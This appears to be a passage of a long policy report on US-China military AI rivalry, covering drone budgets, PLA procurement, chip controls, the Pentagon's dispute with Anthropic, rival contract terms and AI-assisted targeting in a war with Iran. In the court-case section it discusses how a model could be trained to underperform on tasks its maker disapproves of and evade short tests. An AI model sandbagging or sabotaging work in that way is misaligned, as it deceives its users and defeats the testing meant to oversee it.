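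Some of the drone money will probably survive. Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the White House's request from the reconciliation package into the ordinary budget, with drones among their priorities. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that if the package failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

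The Pentagon might also struggle to spend the full amount well. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, calculates that the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year, and doubts that the group has enough contracting staff or testing facilities to cope. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A November memo obtained by Vincent describes part of its mission as "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on stopping drones than the United States spends on sending them.

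### What the PLA wants to buy

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its requests for proposals from suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text.

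The requests cover almost every military use of information. Many are for software to find, identify and track targets, and a few are for software to assess damage after a strike. Some are for decision-support systems that would predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

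Many of the PLA's requests concern the sea. It asked for programs to recognise submarines from sonar data, improve torpedo homing and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Other requests were for software to calculate satellites' orbits or jam their signals. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is concentrating on American strengths, since US submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and American forces depend heavily on satellites.

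Many of the requests have no obvious connection to the United States. They include portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, a tool to search phones for evidence of gambling, and a system to detect early signs of an epidemic. The PLA's interest in decision-support systems also comes partly from its long-standing doubts about its own officers.

Most of the projects were small, none was for a major weapon, and many had to be finished within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret them as experiments, which fits an earlier CSET study of contracts awarded in the same two years. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that the earlier study found 1,560 suppliers, only 338 of which won more than one contract.

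Like the 2020 contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues examined, the requests do not show whether any product worked, and they leave out secret purchases, where weapons meant for a war with the United States are most likely to be. The study's definition of "AI-related" includes data storage and virtual reality, so the figure of 9,000 probably overstates the number of AI projects. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or served several purposes, so the emphasis on American strengths is their judgement rather than a count. They also assumed a military use for ocean-monitoring requests that could have been for safety or research. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so its interpretation is hard for outsiders to check.

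### Chip export controls

The United States has also tried to slow China down. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China, and it refused most applications. It justified the rules by saying that the PLA could use such chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, plan operations faster and improve its autonomous systems. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, partly because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers.

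Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA is seeking American-designed chips and uses Chinese language models trained on such chips. They conclude that looser controls would help the PLA modernise, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) makes the argument at greater length. But a program that recognises ships in satellite images does not need thousands of the best chips, and an army can take first pick of its country's chips. The controls therefore limit China's AI industry more reliably than they limit the PLA. They would matter most for military uses that depend on frontier models.

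The controls were still in force in late 2026, but President Trump had made a large exception to them. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the newest, in return for a 25 per cent fee. Critics said this compromised national security, according to a summary of Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Supporters of such sales reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Allowing the sales for a fee is hard to reconcile with the argument that these chips are too dangerous for the PLA to have. It is unclear how many H200s have reached Chinese buyers.

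Beijing calls the US export controls an attempt to hold back China's development, and it has responded with controls of its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and military sensors, and in 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in the magnets in missiles and fighter jets. That November it suspended the metals ban and the broadest of the rare-earth rules as part of a trade truce. It has also put state money into Chinese chipmakers and discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products.

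This is a security dilemma outside the arms industry. Washington meant to keep a military technology from a rival, but Beijing saw an attack on its economy, and its response exposed a weakness in American weapons production. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $48.8 billion for critical minerals, nearly as much as for autonomous systems.

### Does it count as an arms race?

Statistical studies often treat a build-up as fast enough to be an arms race if military spending grows by at least 8 per cent a year for three years in both countries. By the Department of War's figures, total American defence funding rose 17 per cent in fiscal 2026, and the fiscal 2027 request would add another 44 per cent. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, just below the threshold, but it leaves out some military spending. These totals also cover everything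 from nuclear submarines to barracks repairs, so they are a poor measure of spending on AI.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. He repeated the point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, noting that AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He thinks the United States and China are competing to get their armed forces to adopt the technology.

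The fiscal 2027 request provides a check on his figure. The right-hand columns of the table leave out the $46.0 billion for data centres and the $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance, and compare the rest with the ordinary budget of $1.1 trillion.

| Budget line | Full request | Share of $1.45 trillion | Without the special package | Share of $1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | 4.0% | $12.5 billion | 1.1% |
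| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | 3.7% | $14.8 billion | 1.3% |
| Both | $112.5 billion | 7.8% | $27.3 billion | 2.5% |

Scharre's 1 per cent is about right for AI if the package fails, but the true share is about four times as high if it passes in full. Adding autonomous systems raises the share further, but that line also pays for airframes, engines and remotely piloted drones, and much of it has little to do with AI. The AI line is also an imprecise measure of military AI spending, since it includes communications networks and data centres that would support office work as well as military planning.

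Neither line includes spending on AI within the many ship, aircraft and intelligence programmes that the budget lists under other names. Nor does either include what private companies have spent developing the frontier models that the Pentagon uses. AI's small share of the defence budget is therefore weak evidence that the overall effort is small.

Growth is a better test of an arms race than share, and it also depends on Congress. With the package, American spending on autonomous systems would be about four times the fiscal 2026 request. Without it, spending would rise by roughly a tenth, which would hardly be a race. Nobody outside the Chinese government can calculate the growth in China's spending, though some researchers told the New York Times that China spends a comparable amount to America on military AI.

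Scharre's claim about adoption is better supported than his percentage. In a March commentary, Scharre (2026) blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military cultures that resist change, and called blaming ethical concerns a fallacy. Senators of both parties on the Senate Appropriations Committee see similar problems. In their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they criticize slow purchasing of new technology and the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields".

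But a competition over adoption can be dangerous without increasing military budgets, since a force that skips tests to field a system sooner may save money. Scharre warned in 2021 that belief in an arms race could by itself lead rivals to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe AI, and Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" comes close to that fear. Scharre supports the January strategy's emphasis on speed but says that the Pentagon's methods for checking AI systems need to catch up.

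The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues instead that the two superpowers are already in a "barely controlled" AI race, restrained only by money and physical limits. He and Scharre disagree partly because they are counting different things. Ferguson is describing all AI development, most of it civilian, while Scharre's percentage refers to military budgets. Within military AI, the term "arms race" fits drones and unmanned aircraft much better than software, because each side can see and copy the other's hardware.

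### What is driving the build-up

Rivalry with China is only one of the reasons American officials give. The Department of War justifies the mass purchase of small drones by "lessons learned from recent conflicts", the most important of which is the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones have become deadlier than artillery. A small drone that flies a few miles is of limited use over the long distances of the western Pacific, so Drone Dominance looks more like a response to Ukraine than to China. The Fury and the longer-range attack drones that DroneXL describes as suited to the Pacific look more like a response to China.

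The Pentagon would need to defend its bases against drones even if China built none. In a June article, Scharre (2026) argued that cheap drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups threaten American forces in ways they could not before, and cited the war with Iran as the first example.

The PLA has also been studying the war in Ukraine, and one of its requests was for software to translate Ukrainian documents quickly. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange battlefield knowledge. Lessons from the war soon become hard to separate from fear of a rival, because once the Pentagon has learned from Ukraine what massed drones can do, it worries about what China, which can manufacture far more of them, might do with the same knowledge.

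Both countries might also be modernising in parallel, each for its own reasons. In November 2016 a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at the Zhuhai air show. The Pentagon had released 103 small drones from fighter jets over California a few weeks earlier but did not announce the test until January 2017, so neither can have been a reply to the other. Horowitz told the New York Times that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody talks about an "electricity arms race". The PLA's phone searches, epidemic warnings and remedies for weak officers fit this explanation well, but its interest in submarines does not, because a force that was only modernising would have less reason to concentrate on the one area where American ships are hardest to find.

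Commercial lobbying explains the talk of a race better than it explains the weapons being built. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline from a research group critical of the technology industry, begins in November 2017, when Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would dominate AI industries by 2030. The institute describes how people used such warnings to resist rules on competition, privacy and accountability for algorithms. Business and government are closely linked. Jacob Helberg, who co-founded an annual conference for technology companies and officials, is now an under secretary of state, and he told this year's meeting that "we will win the A.I. race". Companies that sell drones benefit from such talk. But the industry is divided, as Nvidia's opposition to the chip controls shows, and lobbying in Washington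 cannot explain what the PLA buys.

Chinese accounts blame the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of provoking competition among the major powers and pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology, and described the PLA as lagging far behind the leading militaries and at risk of technological surprise. Chinese military writers also point to the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy announced in 2014 that relied on AI and autonomous systems to preserve America's lead. When the New York Times asked about the current build-up, Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China had proposed international frameworks for military AI and called for "a prudent and responsible attitude".

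This account is partly right. The Third Offset came three years before China's national AI plan, and the United States still spends far more on defence. But the account omits China's own ambitions, above all towards Taiwan, and it describes China as catching up when its programme leads the world in some areas, such as the mass production of drones. American officials similarly describe their military as behind and its purchases as a response to China's. Both militaries can truthfully say they are behind, because each is behind in some areas.

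The more each side's build-up is a response to the other's, the more the US and China could achieve by agreeing to stop. A deal might slow work on drones that fly beside fighter jets or on finding submarines. It would do little about small attack drones and base defences, which both militaries would still want because of what they have seen in other countries' wars.

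## How the competition reaches AI companies

The American armed forces buy frontier models instead of training their own. When Defense Secretary Hegseth declared in January 2026 that military AI was a race, the pressure reached AI companies through their contracts. Anthropic refused the new contract terms, and by October the Pentagon had stopped using its products. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted versions of the terms.

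### From the January memo to a contract clause

Hegseth's AI strategy is a six-page memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). It starts from President Trump's policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI. It names no rival country and describes the United States as already ahead of its adversaries in bringing AI into the armed forces. Hegseth still calls military AI a race several times, and his orders treat delay as the main danger.

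Officials must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and must make this a main criterion for purchases. A new "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification as possible "blockers". Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the memo does not mention the directive.

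The order that led to the dispute comes near the end. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He told the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The deadline applied directly only to Pentagon officials, but a company that wanted to keep its contract would have to accept the clause.

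Before the new clause, a supplier could list uses for which it thought its model unfit. Under the clause, only the law sets limits. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and federal agencies can often buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Few agencies had enough staff to make much use of these records, but AI could combine them into profiles of millions of people.

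### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails and internal memos. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than ordinary customers get, allowing uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

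That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove all but two, those against mass surveillance of Americans and against "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without human control.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. That judgement could change as models improve. On surveillance, the company said that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". Better models would not remove this objection and might strengthen it.

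Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats were at odds, since the second treated Claude as too valuable to lose even though the first treated it as too dangerous to keep.

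Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as accounting.

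The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. It excluded the company from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, either directly or through another contractor. On the same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael had argued for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused the company of demanding a say in operational decisions, using the press to pressure the department, and questioning the use of Claude in an operation that its contract allowed.

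Anthropic countered the first of these charges in court with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The last charge rested on an Anthropic executive's remark to a software contractor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

The charge about operational decisions has more merit. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the department could call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. They may have meant this as a concession. But an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for an executive to answer the phone, and a government that has to ask its supplier for permission has in effect given that supplier a veto.

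Supporters of the Pentagon object to such limits on principle, even if the limits are sensible. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier which keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the forces that rely on it. Supporters also argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and that Congress should change the surveillance law if it is out of date.

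Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but he argued that a company may also decide what it sells. The Pentagon's spokesman said during the dispute that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two limits would have restricted the military little, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

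None of the reasons in Michael's memo, as Judge Lin describes them, concerns China. Michael made the connection in a television interview that week, saying that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing that it would hold back. The rivalry seems to have made the Pentagon less willing to accept a limit on future weapons, even one it had no current plan to cross. It explains much less about the limit on surveillance of Americans at home.

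### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The courts reached opposite results. One law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that the Pentagon could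 not trust the company. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose penalties that went far beyond that.

The government, however, won the case in Washington. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers in wartime. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to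 stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary. The ruling also covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, as Bot Mutiny explains in the blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two courts' views of the technical risk are easier to reconcile than their rulings. As Judge Lin found, a delivered model does not change, but the supplier trains the next one, and Hegseth wants each new model in service within 30 days. A company could in principle train a model to do poor work on tasks the company disapproves of. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version, but a short test could miss this. The same risk exists with every supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic differed from them in having announced its objections, which a company planning sabotage would have had good reason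 to hide.

Both cases were still open in the autumn. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order was also unresolved in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In the meantime, military contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic but may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Neither court ruled on whether a model like Claude should control weapons.

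### Removing Claude, with an exception

The Pentagon kept removing Claude while the cases continued. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product in their systems by 1 September, almost a month before the department-wide deadline, according to memos obtained by Breaking Defense (2026). A week after Judge Lin's August ruling, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had settled its differences with the administration. Michael publicly contradicted him, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026). He could do so because the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

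Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described a hurried move to other companies' models. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in Maven, where Claude had helped analyse intelligence.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, appears to have been an exception. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organisations to find and repair software flaws. Judge Lin cites news reports that the NSA began deploying it that month, a few weeks after the designation. In June President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The order allows a few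 waivers for pressing needs, and Breaking Defense (2026) mentioned the NSA as a reported case.

Judge Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that it is reasonable to accept a risk for one urgent purpose but not for hundreds of others. The terms on which the NSA uses Mythos are secret, so the public does not know whether they include the two limits.

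Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier models out of military intelligence work. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The suppliers' position is much like the prisoner's dilemma between states. Each might prefer that all of them insist on limits, but one that insists alone loses the work to a rival. Hegseth made this point to Amodei when he mentioned his many other suppliers.

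### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published excerpts on 28 February and amended them on 2 March after criticism from its staff and the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the first deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified systems a few days before OpenAI did. Google, which had dropped its public pledge against weapons work in 2025, signed in April.

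None of the full contracts is public. Outsiders know about OpenAI's from the company itself and about the other two mostly from press reports, chiefly an account of Google's terms in The Information, a technology news site. The table therefore shows the terms as reported in early 2026, with Anthropic's earlier terms for comparison.

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Safety filters | Company veto |
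|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Prohibited if lethal | Prohibited on a mass scale | Record risk scores but cannot block anything | None over operations; exceptions to the two limits needed its consent |
| OpenAI, 28 February | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information, in line with existing law | OpenAI runs its own | None; it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms |
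| OpenAI, 2 March | Unchanged | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Not public | None known |
| Google | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | Google helps change them at the government's request | The contract rules it out |

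OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's two limits, but its weapons clause is much weaker. The clause applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon that passed the directive's reviews could therefore use OpenAI's model without breaking the contract. OpenAI also said that later rule changes would not loosen the agreement, because it refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The published text gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but the clause about human control mentions Pentagon policy without a date. The update of the directive that President Trump has ordered could therefore loosen that clause.

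The company relied more on engineering than on wording. It would supply its models only through the cloud, not install them on drones or other equipment. It argued that this kept them out of autonomous weapons. The restriction protects against a drone with a model on board, but does less to prevent a model in a distant data centre from choosing targets and sending them to drones over a network. CSIS would count such a system as an autonomous weapon once it could act without an operator.

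The March amendment improved protections against surveillance. It covers data that agencies buy, the gap in the law that had worried Anthropic. OpenAI also said that the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies could not use its models without a further agreement. However, the word "intentional" leaves room for information about Americans that an agency picks up while looking for something else. The clause also forbids some things that the law allows, so it is unclear how it fits with the June order against companies that restrict government use.

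Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked in March. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the weapons clause gives his complaint some support.

### Why "should not" binds nobody

Google's clause is worded more weakly than a normal contractual prohibition. It names two uses for which Google's AI is "not intended" and "should not be used": domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight and control. Contracts normally create duties with words such as "shall" or "must". American procurement rules define "shall" as an imperative and "should" as an expected course of action, to be followed unless inappropriate in the circumstances. The phrase "not intended for" describes a purpose without forbidding any use. Even if the clause said "shall not", it would depend on what counts as "appropriate"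 oversight, which it does not define.

The rest of the reported contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it obliges the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the Pentagon decided that a use was lawful and properly supervised, Google would have no clear claim of breach. The wording may still have some effect, since an official who wanted to refuse a request could cite it.

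A firmer promise would be difficult to enforce, because a supplier usually can't see what happens on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. The supplier hands its model to the Pentagon or to a contractor, which runs it on government-approved computers, and the records of what people ask it are secret. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means to enforce its policy. Claude Gov's filter gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either.

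A company might learn from a contractor or a newspaper how the military has used its model. An Anthropic executive seems to have been trying to find out in this way when raising the use of Claude in an operation. Michael then cited the conversation as evidence that the company was a risk, and other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

OpenAI's arrangement could let it see more, because it runs its own filters and some of its engineers have security clearances. OpenAI could notice a request to compile files on thousands of Americans. But a request to put a list of coordinates in order may not show whether the list is for food deliveries or air strikes, and staff with clearances could not tell the public what they saw.

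### How Chinese companies supply the PLA

No Chinese AI company has published the terms on which it works for the PLA, so the table above has no Chinese counterpart. The procurement records that CSET studied contain little information about the companies that make China's frontier models.

The best-known case is DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and run. In 2025 Reuters found PLA purchasing notices for systems that used them, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but offered no public proof. The notices alone do not prove willing help, because an army can use a downloadable model without its maker's help or knowledge. The makers of ChatBIT used Meta's Llama this way, although its licence prohibited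 military use.

The evidence on China's largest technology companies is no better. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and a White House memo leaked that November accused Alibaba of helping the PLA target the United States. Both companies denied working for the military in the way the Americans described. They have a motive to deny it, because such labels drive away foreign investors and customers, but Washington also has a motive to accuse them.

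Whether a Chinese company could refuse depends on what the state asks. The PLA buys much of its AI by inviting bids, and a firm can choose not to bid. Some have good commercial reasons not to, because working openly for the military could bring American sanctions and cut off their supply of chips. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, signed a public pledge in 2022 not to put weapons on its robots. Two years later, Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the PLA, which could have bought the robot through a dealer.

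Refusing a direct order would be much harder. Besides the 2017 law on assisting intelligence work, a 2010 law on defence mobilisation obliges companies to hand over civilian resources when the state requisitions them in an emergency. The Communist Party also has committees inside most large private firms, and regulators can seriously harm a company without going to court. In 2020 they halted the share sale of a finance company founded by Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after he criticised them. A Chinese executive who disliked a military request would therefore probably try to delay it or negotiate in private, though there is no public record of any having done so.

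## Errors and escalation when AI is used in war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump's order to stop using Claude. Claude was still running inside the Maven Smart System when the bombing began. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, this was the first war in which American forces used AI to select targets on a large scale. Much of the public evidence on how military AI goes wrong comes from that war, and some comes from Ukraine.

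### How speed leads to errors

Commanders can use the time that targeting software saves to check targets or to attack more of them. A soldier who worked with Maven told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it and 30 without it. At those rates, he would have 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

More accurate software can still lead to more wrong strikes if it proposes many more targets and reviewers have less time to check them. Suppose analysts propose 100 targets a day, of which 4 per cent are wrong, and reviewers catch three quarters of the errors. One wrong strike gets through each day. If new software proposes 1,000 targets a day, of which only 2 per cent are wrong, but rushed reviewers catch only half of the errors, ten wrong strikes get through. The number of wrong strikes is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of targets, e is the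 share that are wrong and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. A shorter check does little harm if e is low enough to keep this number small.

In this invented example, 1 per cent of strikes are wrong whether targeting is slow or fast. A force that planned to hit 1,000 targets regardless of speed would make ten mistakes, whether it took ten days or one. But the slower campaign gives officers time to learn from their mistakes. If they hit a hospital by mistake on the first day, they can check whether other targets came from the same faulty list. Faster targeting may also tempt commanders to attack places they would otherwise have left alone.

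Reviewers can miss errors even when they have time, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and overlook problems it has not flagged. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, although the program was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli army denied that the program chose targets and said that analysts examined each target independently.

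Errors could spread even faster if each side let its software respond to the other's. Something similar happened harmlessly in 2011, when two Amazon booksellers used programs to price a biology book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it passed $23 million before anyone stepped in, even though both programs were working as designed. This growth is the unstable case in Richardson's equations, with rounds that take a day instead of a year.

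If two military warning systems were each set to stay slightly above the other's alert level, each would keep raising the other's. There is no public record of this happening. Stock exchanges have had similar spirals and now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can halt both sides of a war in this way.

### What Maven did in the war with Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) draws on a March talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven picked out targets, found the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggested weapons and lines of attack. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems, but could now go from target to attack by clicking on a screen. With Claude added, the software could also sort targets by type, rank them by importance, read damage reports after a strike, and produce a new list within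 minutes.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

It is less clear how many of these targets the software found. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the armed forces use AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from lists that people have compiled over decades. But The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be right if the software mostly ranked sites already on the lists and matched weapons to them, which would have sped up targeting more than it added new information.

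The speed did not bring a quick victory. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Klare puts the toll at over 170. Some lower figures count only the children. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died, according to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI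 for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the Iranian school, and the United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility. But officials involved in the internal inquiry told reporters that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had carried out the strike. The Pentagon has not published that inquiry. The military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

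Every detailed account describes out-of-date data. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a program with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Satellite photographs from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to a Chinese state television summary of the American reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

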